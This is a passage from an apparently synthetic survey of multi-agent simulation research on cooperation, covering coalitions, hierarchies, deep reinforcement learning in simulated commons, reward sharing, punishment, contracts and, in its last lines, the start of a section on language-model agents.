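|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | Uncooperative |
| Rewiring only | Uncooperative | Uncooperative |
| Coalitions only | Uncooperative | Cooperative |
| Both | Cooperative | Cooperative |

Rewiring alone failed because agents without a coalition did not know who would make a better neighbour, so they chose more or less at random. Coalitions alone were enough only where hubs could quickly gather agents into a few large groups. With both mechanisms, a single coalition eventually included everyone, so every agent knew every other agent's score. In ten runs on initially scale-free networks, the whole population always converged on one cooperative strategy, most often *k* = −4.

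This coalition raises cooperation without binding anyone, and the separate runs show the effect of each part. But the agents it produces are easy to exploit. An agent with *k* = −4 refuses to give only when the recipient's score has fallen to −5. Scores are reset after every round, and a round has at most as many encounters as there are agents, so the average agent gets at most one chance to give. Few agents could refuse five times before the reset. A newcomer that never gave would receive almost as much as the others without giving anything up, and other agents would soon imitate it.

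The simulations include no such newcomer, because agents change strategy only by copying and the defecting strategies have died out by then. The agents also report their scores honestly. Peleteiro and colleagues leave the problem of agents that conceal their real scores to later work. A coalition whose only service is information would be especially vulnerable to such agents.

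## Simulated hierarchies

A coalition leader has to attract members, but a hierarchy can place agents under a superior whether or not they want one. Learners on a grid who play the iterated prisoner's dilemma as members of a hierarchy or a coalition end up cooperating, especially where coalitions form. However, the program makes coalition members cooperate with one another, so this difference does not show that hierarchy is the weaker institution.

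Researchers also use "hierarchy" for arrangements that have little in common. In some, supervisors collect reports and advise the agents below them. In others, agents hand power to a sovereign who changes their payoffs, or fight until each knows whom it can beat. The agents at the bottom usually bear the burden, and an agent at the top could often gain by misusing its position.

### Supervisors who advise

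*Evolution of Cooperative Hunting in Artificial Multi-layered Societies* (Bao and Banzhaf, 2020) models how animals in ranked groups might come to hunt together. Its agents play a stag hunt. Two agents earn 15 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it earns 2 and the other earns 4. An agent's only reason to defect is fear that its partner will, so cooperation should be easier to reach than in a prisoner's dilemma.

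The subordinates live in square clusters on a grid, with one supervisor per cluster, and choose their prey by Q-learning. Each round has four further steps:

1. Each subordinate reports its action and payoff to its supervisor.
2. The supervisor combines the reported actions into one recommendation, giving more weight to subordinates it trusts. A subordinate's weight moves 80% of the way towards 1 if it has just cooperated with the supervisor, and 80% of the way towards 0 if it has not. A weight of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.9 or 0.1.
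3. The supervisor compares its subordinates' average payoff with that of another supervisor's group, and probably copies the other's recommendation if that group earned more.
4. Subordinates whose action matches the recommendation lower their learning and exploration rates by 10%. Those whose action differs raise both by 10%.

Agents do not have to follow their supervisor's advice, but it makes those that agree with the supervisor slower to change and those that disagree quicker to change. The advice also favours cooperation from the start, because supervisors listen most to agents that have cooperated with them.

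The ranking also changes payoffs in a way that discourages cooperation. A supervisor who hunts stag keeps half of the usual earnings, and a subordinate keeps a quarter. Hare hunters of either rank lose only a tenth, to thieves. The last row of this table shows how likely a partner must be to cooperate before stag becomes the better choice, ignoring a small chance that agents refuse to play with a known defector.

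| | No ranks | Supervisor | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Hunts hares, other hunts the stag | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Both hunt hares | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Hunts the stag alone | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of cooperation needed | 6% | 30% | 94% |

Without ranks, an agent should hunt the stag even if its partner will probably defect. A subordinate has to be almost certain that its partner will cooperate, and even then it gains only 0.15 by hunting the stag. If the stag were worth 12 instead of 15, two cooperating subordinates would get 3 each, less than the 3.6 from defecting on a cooperator but more than the 2.7 from mutual defection. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma, while their supervisors would still be in a stag hunt. Bao and Banzhaf calculated that, in general, a subordinate with a cooperative partner prefers the stag only if it is worth more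 than 3.6 times the hare. For a supervisor, the threshold is 1.8 times.

The share that stag hunters give up goes to no one else. Two cooperating subordinates forgo 22.5 between them, and no supervisor receives any of it. The ranking therefore lowers the payoff from cooperating, most of all for agents at the bottom, and the advice has to overcome this disincentive.

Bao and Banzhaf counted cooperation as established if at least 90% of agents cooperated within 10,000 rounds. With 16 subordinates per supervisor, cooperation was higher in a society of 153 agents than in larger ones of up to 1,088. With the number of subordinates fixed at 1,024, cooperation was generally higher in larger clusters. They attribute both results to each supervisor seeing a larger share of the society.

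Clusters of four had a higher average payoff than expected for their size. Those runs had 256 supervisors among 1,280 agents, and supervisors keep more from each hunt. A society can thus raise its average payoff by promoting more agents to supervisor, without any agent cooperating more.

All of these runs had supervisors, so they show how the shape of a hierarchy matters but not whether having one raises cooperation. A useful comparison would be runs with the advice but without the unequal shares. The supervisors also cannot mislead anyone, because the program computes their recommendations by a fixed rule. A supervisor that chose its advice selfishly would still have some reason to recommend the stag, since it earns more from a shared stag than from hares.

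### A sovereign who changes the payoffs

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common authority live in a state of war, and that they can escape it only by giving their power to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, applied this argument to Q-learners.

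The learners play what Long calls the Civilization Game. Up to four agents start in the corners of a small grid and take turns moving one square. Every square an agent enters becomes its territory, and on each turn it earns 1 point per square it holds. An agent that enters another's territory gains a bonus of 10 points and the owner loses 25, so each invasion lowers their combined score by 15.

Suppose four agents divide a board of 16 squares equally. If all of them stay on their own land, each earns 4 a turn. Leaving aside the value of captured squares, one turn's payoffs are as follows:

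| | Not invaded | Invaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays on its own land** | 4 | −21 |
| **Invades a neighbour** | 14 | −11 |

Invading yields 10 more than not invading in either column, but everyone is worse off if everyone invades, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Some scholars read Hobbes's state of nature as a stag hunt, in which the sovereign only needs to assure people that others will keep the peace. Assurance is not enough here, because an agent that is certain its neighbours will not invade still gains 10 by invading. Consistent with Hobbes's view that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words", the sovereign has to impose a fine of more than 10.

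Long first tested ordinary Q-learners, with a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.1. Four of them scored hardly better than agents that moved at random, and their occasional improvements did not last. The size of the game, and not only the dilemma, may explain this. By Long's count, the game has about 67 million possible situations with four players on this board, and a Q-learner keeps separate estimates for each. An agent that rarely meets the same situation twice may keep invading simply because it has not yet learned much about the game.

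Long then made three additions. The agents considered how their behaviour would affect the others' learning, much as LOLA agents do. They could vote by majority, and the vote led to a sovereign who changed their rewards. Long reports that agents with all three additions played cooperatively.

Anticipating other agents or imposing a large enough fine could produce cooperation alone. Two LOLA agents often learn to retaliate and cooperate without a sovereign, and a large enough fine makes peace the best choice even for an agent that anticipates nothing. The success of the combination therefore does not show how much the sovereign contributes. Measuring that would require comparing agents that anticipate one another with and without a sovereign.

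Changing rewards inside a program also takes no effort, whereas a real sovereign has to find invaders and enforce the fine. Hobbes's subjects make this enforcement possible by giving up both their power and their right to take whatever they can. Since the sovereign's authority is absolute, they have no means of punishing a ruler who invades them. A vote can establish a ruler by consent, but it does not remove the ruler's later temptation to invade. A sovereign who held land in this game and was exempt from the fine could still gain 10 from each invasion.

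### Pecking orders

Hierarchies can also arise without advice, votes or an official ruler. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Chicken, a game in which each player acts as a "hawk" or a "dove". A hawk wins against a dove, two doves tie, and two hawks crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

In Chicken, the best reply to an aggressive player, or hawk, is to give way, because losing is better than crashing, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a defector is to defect. One player in Chicken can therefore dominate another indefinitely without either having a reason to change.

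Each population had six agents, which the program repeatedly split into random pairs. Each agent had its own neural network, trained to raise its own score, and saw only its opponent's identity. In the populations that Rachum and colleagues examined closely, one agent in every pair came to usually play hawk and the other dove. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies out of a possible 32,768. Most were simple rankings, but 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

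The agents all began with the same abilities, so their ranks reflected chance rather than ability. The ranks depended on the agents recognising one another. As Rachum and colleagues replaced more of the observed identities with random ones, the two agents in a pair differed less in aggressiveness.

These hierarchies are conventions that each agent follows because doing so is its best response to the others. Nobody imposed them, and they changed neither the payoffs nor the available actions. They can also outlast the agents that created them. Rachum and colleagues moved two experienced agents into a new group with four untrained ones and trained the newcomers. In the median group, 80% of the relationships between newcomers matched those between the agents they had replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance.

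The experienced agents took no part in the encounters between newcomers, so they must have influenced those encounters indirectly. When experienced agents gave way to newcomers, the newcomers may have learned that aggression worked and then tried it on others. In this way, a predecessor's bad luck can leave an agent with a low rank.

The effect on welfare depends on the alternative. Suppose a win pays 4, a tie 3, a loss 1 and a crash 0. In a simple ranking of six agents, the average payoffs per encounter are:

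| Rank | 1 (top) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

If the agents could not tell one another apart, each would act as a hawk half the time in equilibrium and average 2. The hierarchy raises the average to 2.5 by preventing crashes, though it leaves the two lowest agents worse off. If everyone always acted as a dove, all would earn 3, and only the top two agents earn more than that in the hierarchy.

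A pecking order therefore helps a group that would otherwise fight, but most members would do better with mutual restraint. Subordinates give up rewards to avoid fights, and nothing keeps the top agent from being aggressive, because the others have learned to accept its aggression. Rachum and colleagues note that a higher rank always brings a higher reward in their game, and they suggest adding a penalty for being dominant. In a fishery, such an order could settle which boat gets the best spot without a collision, but it would not limit how much the boats catch.

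### When rank decides who keeps the harvest

*Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020) models how hierarchy can affect a public good. It simulates 500 groups whose members first produce a shared resource and then fight over it. Agents can also internalise norms, meaning that they come to value contributing for its own sake.

In each round, a member can spend 1 on the communal work. Every member receives an equal share of the result, which depends on the group's total effort compared with that of the average group. Each agent then fights a random opponent from its own group, and the agent with the higher score wins 90% of the time. The winner takes the loser's share from that round and gains a point, while the loser drops a point.

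After the communal work, an agent has a 75% chance of reconsidering whether to contribute. When it does, it usually picks the action with the higher utility:

$$u=(1-\eta)\,F(r)\,\pi+v\,\eta\,x$$

Here π is the payoff the agent expects from the work, and *x* is 1 if it contributes and 0 otherwise. The number η, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent has internalised the norm, and *v*, set to 1, is the value of following it. *F*(*r*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*r*/2)) is the weight on material payoffs, which rises with the agent's score *r*. The weight is above 0.99 at a score of +10 but below 0.01 at −10, because somebody stronger will probably take whatever a low-scoring agent receives.

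Agents cannot change η during their lives. Every 40 rounds a new generation replaces them, inheriting η with random mutations. Groups that worked harder leave more successors, as do the members of each group who kept more of the proceeds. The simulation ran for 10,000 rounds, or 250 generations, and began with η at or below 0.05.

Lozano and colleagues compared unlimited scores with two ways of limiting them. One kept scores between 0 and the group size, and the other reduced every score by a fixed fraction each round.

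| Scores | Groups of 8 | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | About 50% contribute; almost no internalisation | Contributions reach about 90% early in each generation, then fall to about 50% |
| Confined to a range | 70–90% contribute; average η about 0.4 | Contributions fall back towards 50%; less internalisation |
| Fading | Almost everyone contributes if at least half of each score fades | Very high contributions at every rate of fading |

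With unlimited scores, the winners of the first few fights keep winning. In groups of eight, the lower half of the society does the communal work, while the upper half contributes nothing and takes the proceeds. Lozano and colleagues explain that low-ranked agents work because it is their only source of income, and they keep that income in rounds when nobody defeats them. The utility formula suggests that they also work because they put so little weight on material payoffs that even a very weak norm can determine what they do. But they have few offspring, so the norm does not spread.

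Agents still differ in rank when their scores are confined to a range. Most collect at the top or bottom of the range, where they often meet opponents with the same score and win about half the time. A few unlucky rounds can lower a high-ranked agent's score, and in small groups rank has little effect on how much an agent accumulates. Low-ranked agents therefore reproduce about as often as others and pass on the norm. In groups of 24, the range is wider and agents move through it less, so payoffs depend on rank again and the top agents stop contributing.

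Lozano and colleagues conclude that hierarchy and cooperation can coexist, and they suggest that the risk of falling in rank acts as punishment does in other models. The runs with fading scores support a less favourable reading, because in groups of eight, contributions rose as scores faded faster and fights came closer to coin tosses. Much of the pressure to contribute also comes from outside the hierarchy, since the program gives hard-working groups more successors. On this evidence, cooperation survives better when rank has less influence over who keeps the harvest.

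The argument for the other reading is that contests may help agents internalise the norm. Internalisation was weaker in groups of 24 when faster fading made rank less important, but stronger in groups of eight. The model also leaves out how a society would limit its strongest members. The program caps their scores or makes those scores fade, but in a real group someone would have to take power from agents who gain by keeping it.

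### What keeps a ruler from defecting

Followers may check a selfish ruler by copying it. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2005) studies leaders who can influence others but not command them. Its 10,000 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Nowak and May's grid, where mutual cooperation earns each agent 1 and exploiting a cooperator earns *b*. The agents start on a random network with an average of eight partners each, and each agent copies the action of the highest earner among itself and its partners.

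An agent that copies a defector may also replace its link to that defector with a link to a random agent. A successful defector therefore turns its partners into defectors and may then lose them, whereas a successful cooperator earns more as its partners copy it. On a fixed network, cooperation declined as *b* rose and almost disappeared at about *b* = 1.75. When agents could change partners, more than 90% cooperated throughout the range Eguíluz and colleagues tested, up to *b* = 2.

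That figure excludes runs in which everyone ended up defecting, which were common in small populations. When *b* = 1.6 and links changed slowly, this happened in 80% of runs with 1,000 agents and 6% of runs with 10,000.

In the cooperative runs, a few cooperators with many partners became leaders, and in one run about half of the population copied a single leader directly or through others. These leaders earned more than any defector, but defectors exploited cooperators and earned more than they did on average. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, could be twice as high as on a random network.

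A leader has a strong short-term incentive to defect. With 40 cooperating partners and *b* = 1.7, it earns 40 a round by cooperating and would earn 68 by defecting. But its partners would then copy it, and mutual defection pays 0. If they never returned to cooperation, defecting would be a mistake for any leader with

$$\gamma>\frac{b-1}{b}\approx 0.41$$

A patient leader therefore has a selfish reason to keep cooperating, because if it defected, its followers would soon defect against it. The leaders in the model, however, keep cooperating only because none of their partners earns more. At round 500 of one run, Eguíluz and colleagues made the top leader defect. Defection cascaded through the network, and cooperation recovered only after large swings. Learners that explore would sooner or later set off such a cascade by accident.

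The check works because the leader's income depends on its followers' cooperation. A leader who taxes followers' earnings also benefits when they cooperate. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a 20% tax on ten followers who play one another in pairs yields 6 a round if they all cooperate and 2 if they all defect. A leader who kept the fines from defectors would have the opposite incentive, because its income would disappear once everyone cooperated.

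Even a ruler who profits from cooperation may take more than cooperation adds. In Salazar and colleagues' simulations on small-world networks, leaders did this until they had to compete for members. A subordinate in a pecking order has no rival leader to join, and it loses more by fighting back than by giving way.

Hierarchy is therefore most likely to help when fighting is worse for everyone than giving way, or when those at the top earn more if their followers cooperate and lose income if their followers leave. Where rank only decides who takes what others have produced, those at the top collect the gains and have no reason to contribute.

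## Deep reinforcement learning in simulated commons

Most of the simulated agents so far choose from a short list of moves, one of which the programmer has labelled as cooperation. A fishing crew has no single move that counts as cooperation, and a new crew has to learn how to fish while it learns whether to limit its catch. Researchers have therefore placed learning agents in small game worlds, where cooperation takes a series of actions that the agents have to discover.

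Leibo and colleagues call such a game a sequential social dilemma if some policies count as cooperative, others count as defecting, and their long-run payoffs against one another meet the conditions for a social dilemma. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it sees. A game screen has far too many possible states for a Q-learning table, so these agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values the table would otherwise store.

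### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two of these games in 2017. In Gathering, two players walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only benefit is keeping the other player away from the apples. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often when apples grew back slowly or hits removed a rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful.

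Gathering has no explicit payoff matrix, so Leibo and colleagues estimated one from trained agents. They took peaceful policies from settings with plentiful apples and aggressive policies from settings with scarce ones, and played them against each other in every combination. The average scores gave them R, S, T and P. When these scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Players have a reason to attack out of greed, because removing a peaceful rival leaves all the apples to the attacker. They also have a reason to attack out of fear, because a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players each get some by repeatedly removing each other.

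In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting together counts as cooperation, and it became more common as the bonus for a joint capture and the distance grew. Depending on the settings, the payoffs estimated from the agents' play formed a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of Chicken.

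Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A payoff matrix doesn't represent this difference in difficulty.

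In both games, agents that cared more about the future defected more. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, patience helps cooperation because a partner can retaliate later. But these agents chose their actions from the current screen alone, with no memory of earlier behaviour. In Gathering, patience also encourages aggression, because aiming takes time now and the extra apples come later.

### Twelve harvesters in an orchard

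Gathering has no stock that players can destroy. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, added one. Twelve agents harvest apples, and an empty spot is more likely to regrow its apple when there are others within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |
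| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

A patch cut from five apples to two regrows ten times more slowly, and a patch stripped bare does not regrow until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest nearly optimally without exhausting the apples. When twelve agents harvest together, each bears only part of the damage it causes.

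An agent's own score says little about the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

- **Efficiency** is how many apples the group collects.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it equals 1 when all agents collect the same number.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that ends halfway scores at most about 250.
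- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play. As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam, and here one hit removes a rival for 25 steps.

Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, agents wandered almost at random and then slowly learned to head for dense patches, while apples stayed plentiful. They also learned not to use the beam, which seemed to bring them no benefit. Then they learned to harvest so well that they stripped the orchard by about halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500, they learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. Fighting spread, and efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

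This recovery did not require any agent to learn restraint. Fighting kept some of the harvesters out of the orchard at any time, which gave the apples time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the game. But fighting replaced one social dilemma with another. Late in training, an agent did better by fighting however many others fought, so universal fighting was the equilibrium, although the average harvest was highest when seven agents stayed peaceful. The agents ended up with little more than they had collected by moving randomly.

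The agents also learned to use the beam, which the designers had supplied, to claim territory. When only one of the twelve agents could fire it, that agent drove the others out of a small area, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did. When all could fire, walls that the designers had added with a single entrance made an area easier to defend and raised inequality. On a map where one walled area was richer than the rest, the first agent to learn to guard territory kept its lead throughout training.

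### Teams that share their rewards

Making agents share what they earn can remove the conflict, as it did in the trading coalitions that pooled their earnings. Suppose two players with the standard payoffs split their total equally. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 3, and mutual defection still gives each 1. If only one defects, they split a total of 5 and get 2.5 each. A player now earns 3 by cooperating with a cooperator and 2.5 by defecting. Against a defector, a player earns 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is always better.

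Behavior between teams is harder to predict. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided 30 agents into teams whose members shared rewards equally. Agents played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners, in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by *b*. Each agent saw its partner's team but not its partner's past actions.

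Suppose first that an agent cannot tell who its partner is. With *b* = 5, cooperating adds 4 to the pair's total. If the partner is a teammate, Radke and colleagues count this as 2 for each of them, and if the partner is an outsider, the agent's side loses 1. Cooperating pays if the chance ν of meeting a teammate satisfies 2ν ≥ 1 − ν, which means at least 1/3. For a general cost *c*, the condition is

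$$\nu \ge \frac{2c}{b+c}$$

With five teams of six, the chance was only 1/5. The agents could also see their partner's team, which let them cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else. They did this when *b* was 2. But when *b* was 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders too, and the population earned about as much as if all 30 agents had shared their rewards.

This result is surprising, but the cooperation between teams has a weak basis. An outsider cannot remember a defection and retaliate, so defecting on an outsider always saves the team 1. The cooperation would fail the test of freezing the other agents and letting one learn an exact best reply. It probably survives because an agent in a team of six receives only a sixth of that saving, mixed in with the results of its teammates' games, though a better learner might notice the saving.

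Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, relaxed the sharing. An agent's "credo" is a set of weights on its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. They tested it in Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Cleaning is a contribution to a public good, so this game tests something different from restraint in a commons. Six agents in three teams of two gave these results:

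| Weights (self, team, everyone) | Mean reward | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 250 | Fewer than two clean full-time |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 306 | Two clean, four pick |

Fully selfish agents did worst, because few of them cleaned. Complete sharing was also far from best, because an agent got the same reward no matter who picked an apple. Too many agents therefore settled into cleaning and had little reason to try picking. Giving their own reward a weight of 0.2 led two of them to switch to picking, and the group earned a third more.

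Sharing also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. If an agent in a team of *n* picks an extra apple, its shared reward rises by only 1/*n*, while its teammates' luck keeps moving the average up and down. If their rewards vary independently with standard deviation σ, the ratio of the signal to this noise is

$$\frac{1/n}{\sigma\sqrt{n-1}/n}=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n-1}}$$

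The number of trials needed to detect the effect therefore grows in proportion to *n* − 1, so an agent with 16 teammates needs four times as many as an agent with four. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proved a related result, that the information in a shared reward vanishes as the team grows.

In their experiments, teams of about two to four agents did best. In Cleanup, teams of four split the work well, with two agents cleaning different halves of the river. In teams of six, three agents cleaned, and two of them covered much the same stretch. Reward also fell in larger teams, but this may be partly because each team was the whole population, so a larger team meant more agents sharing the same orchard. The overlapping work is therefore better evidence for the learning problem than the fall in reward is.

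In all these experiments, the agents learned their roles, but the program assigned the teams, set the weights and divided the rewards. No agent could leave its team. In a team of two with one cleaner, the picker gives up half its apples, so it would double its reward if it could leave while its partner kept cleaning.

### Punishment that pays

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), agents keep their own rewards but can punish one another. Populations of five play 2,000 episodes of an iterated prisoner's dilemma, with ten rounds in each. After every round, agents decide whether to punish their own partner, under direct punishment, or a player from another game, under third-party punishment. In some runs they also choose their partners by reputation, a public score that the program raises for cooperating or punishing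 a defector and lowers for defecting or punishing a cooperator.

Punishing lowers the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested refunds of 7 and 12 for punishers whose target had defected. With a refund of 7, the punisher still lost 3 overall, and no population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even when a good reputation could attract partners. With a refund of 12, the punisher gained 2, which removed the second-order free-rider problem, and every population learned to cooperate.

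Dasgupta and Musolesi compare that income to property a punisher takes from an offender, but the offender loses only 3, which doesn't cover a payment of 12. The designers subsidised the enforcement and defined which punishments were just, and the agents learned to respond to those incentives.

With the subsidy, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most cooperation and did so fastest. Yet populations with only direct punishment ended up with the highest total reward. After an early period of punishing cooperators, they learned to punish only defectors, whereas the other populations never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. This made a large difference because punishing a cooperator reduces the population's total reward by 13, while punishing a defector reduces it by only 1 (the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3).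 A population can therefore cooperate more and still earn less reward, as with the pool-punishers who kept paying into their fund.

Partner choice increased cooperation less than its reputation suggests. Agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time, which helped slightly under direct punishment. But they learned more slowly when they had to handle both partner choice and third-party punishment.

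### Payments that adjust to the stakes

If the designers multiplied every other reward and penalty in the game by ten, a refund of 12 would no longer make up for what an agent loses by punishing. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with DRIVE, a method in which agents transfer rewards to one another. DRIVE sets the size of each transfer by comparing what the agents have earned.

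Suppose one player keeps exploiting another under the standard payoffs. The exploiter earns 5 and, because this is no worse than it expected, reports it to its partner. The partner subtracts 5 from its own recent average, 0, and sends back −5. The program adds −5 to the exploiter's reward and subtracts it from the partner's, so the exploiter ends with 0 and the partner with 5. If both have been cooperating, they earn the same and nothing is transferred.

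The table compares the resulting payoffs with those under MATE, an earlier method in which agents acknowledge each other's cooperation with tokens of a fixed value, here 1:

| Player's outcome | Standard game | MATE | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Defects, other cooperates | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under MATE, cooperation is at least as good as defection here. But if every payoff becomes ten times as large and the token stays at 1, a player facing a cooperator gets 49 by defecting and only 32 by cooperating. DRIVE swaps T and S, so cooperation is better whenever R > S and T > P, which is true of every prisoner's dilemma. It remains better if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

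Altmann and colleagues tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a 12-agent harvesting game and Coin. In Coin, any player can pick up any coin for 1 point, but if the coin is another player's colour, that player loses 2 points. With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in harvesting. When rewards changed during training, for example by growing to five times their original size or shrinking to under 2% of it, DRIVE's agents kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE's agents cooperated less in nearly every case, and sometimes less than learners that made no transfers to each other.

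The agents in these experiments learn how to move, but the program handles the payments. An exploiter that sent no report would keep its 5. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gives up the benefits of later exchanges and gains no stable advantage, but in a prisoner's dilemma those benefits are worth less to it than the 5 it keeps. They acknowledge that false replies could penalise innocent agents and that, if nobody follows the protocol, mutual defection becomes possible again. Following the protocol is thus another form of cooperation, which the designers programmed instead of leaving the choice to the agents.

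### Contracts that any agent can refuse

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree on a contract before the game. One agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If all the others accept, the program enforces it, and if anyone refuses, they play the original game. Agents can still defect under the contract, but they lose reward if they do.

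With the standard payoffs, a contract could require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel, so the payoffs are the same as when two teammates split their total. But a contract gives each player a selfish reason to agree, because signing leads to mutual cooperation and a payoff of 3 instead of mutual defection and a payoff of 1.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that this works in a much broader class of games than the prisoner's dilemma. If agents can see the full state of the game and write contracts about any state and action, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. Subgame-perfect means that each agent's plan is its best choice from every point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. But they note that letting agents make gifts during the game cannot change its Nash equilibria. An agent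 that can keep its reward has no reason to give it away at the end.

A contract that produces the highest total can still divide it unfairly. Contracts may include a payment for signing, and a player who expects 1 without a contract will accept any deal that leaves it at least 1. The proposer can demand a signing fee of 2 and finish with 5, while the other player finishes with 1. In the theorem's equilibria, the proposer takes the entire gain from the contract.

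Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in several games. In Cleanup, for instance, one agent can offer another a contract that pays it for each square of river it cleans. With a training procedure designed for contracts, the groups earned about as much as a single controller running all the agents with the same amount of training, and sometimes more. Standard deep learning with contracts also came close to the best possible result in several games.

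Here the agents learned what to propose, what to accept and how to behave afterwards, which is more than they learned in the other remedies. But the designers still supplied perfect enforcement and the rule that one refusal cancels the whole deal. Without that rule, eleven of twelve boats could sign a fishing limit, and the twelfth would do best to stay out and fish freely while the others held back.

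### Playing with strangers

These agents trained for a long time with the same partners. Training in Cleanup took 160 million steps in Radke and colleagues' experiments, and the commons games had at most twelve agents. An agent that has only met partners trained alongside it may have learned to cooperate in a way that depends on those partners' habits. Pairing it with unfamiliar agents, including one that tries to exploit it, would test this.

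In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) designed an agent for a single encounter with an unknown partner. They report that ordinary self-play does not produce such an agent. An agent without memory cannot maintain cooperation with a selfish partner in their games, because the current screen does not show whether that partner has just defected.

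Their agent first learns two policies in self-play, one that maximises both players' total reward and one that maximises only its own. It starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains from each defection. When the partner's total gain passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. With the standard payoffs, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a patient partner, as they were for learners with a longer memory. The agent learns what cooperation and defection look like on the screen, but its designers wrote the rules for retaliating and forgiving.

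Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, observe that many methods for promoting cooperation leave agents more open to exploitation. They show that this trade-off is unavoidable but need not be severe. In the standard game, a player who always defects is sure of at least 1 per round, and cooperating puts that 1 at risk. If the partner also cooperates, the player earns 3. The extra 2 is enough to risk cooperating in two more rounds. A player willing to lose 1 at the start can therefore build up to steady cooperation with a willing partner and lose little to a hostile one.

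Roman and colleagues tested this approach only in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where a bad round loses an agent a few points and the next round starts afresh. In a commons, wrongly trusting others for a season can also reduce the stock that later cooperation would depend on.

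## Experiments with language-model agents

Deep reinforcement learners have to discover by trial and error that apples grow back and that a beam removes a rival. A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and its training text includes many descriptions of overfishing, the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat. Researchers who use one as an agent usually don't train it further. They give it a written description of the game and, in each round, a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a move, often after some written reasoning. Any adaptation during the game comes from this growing record.

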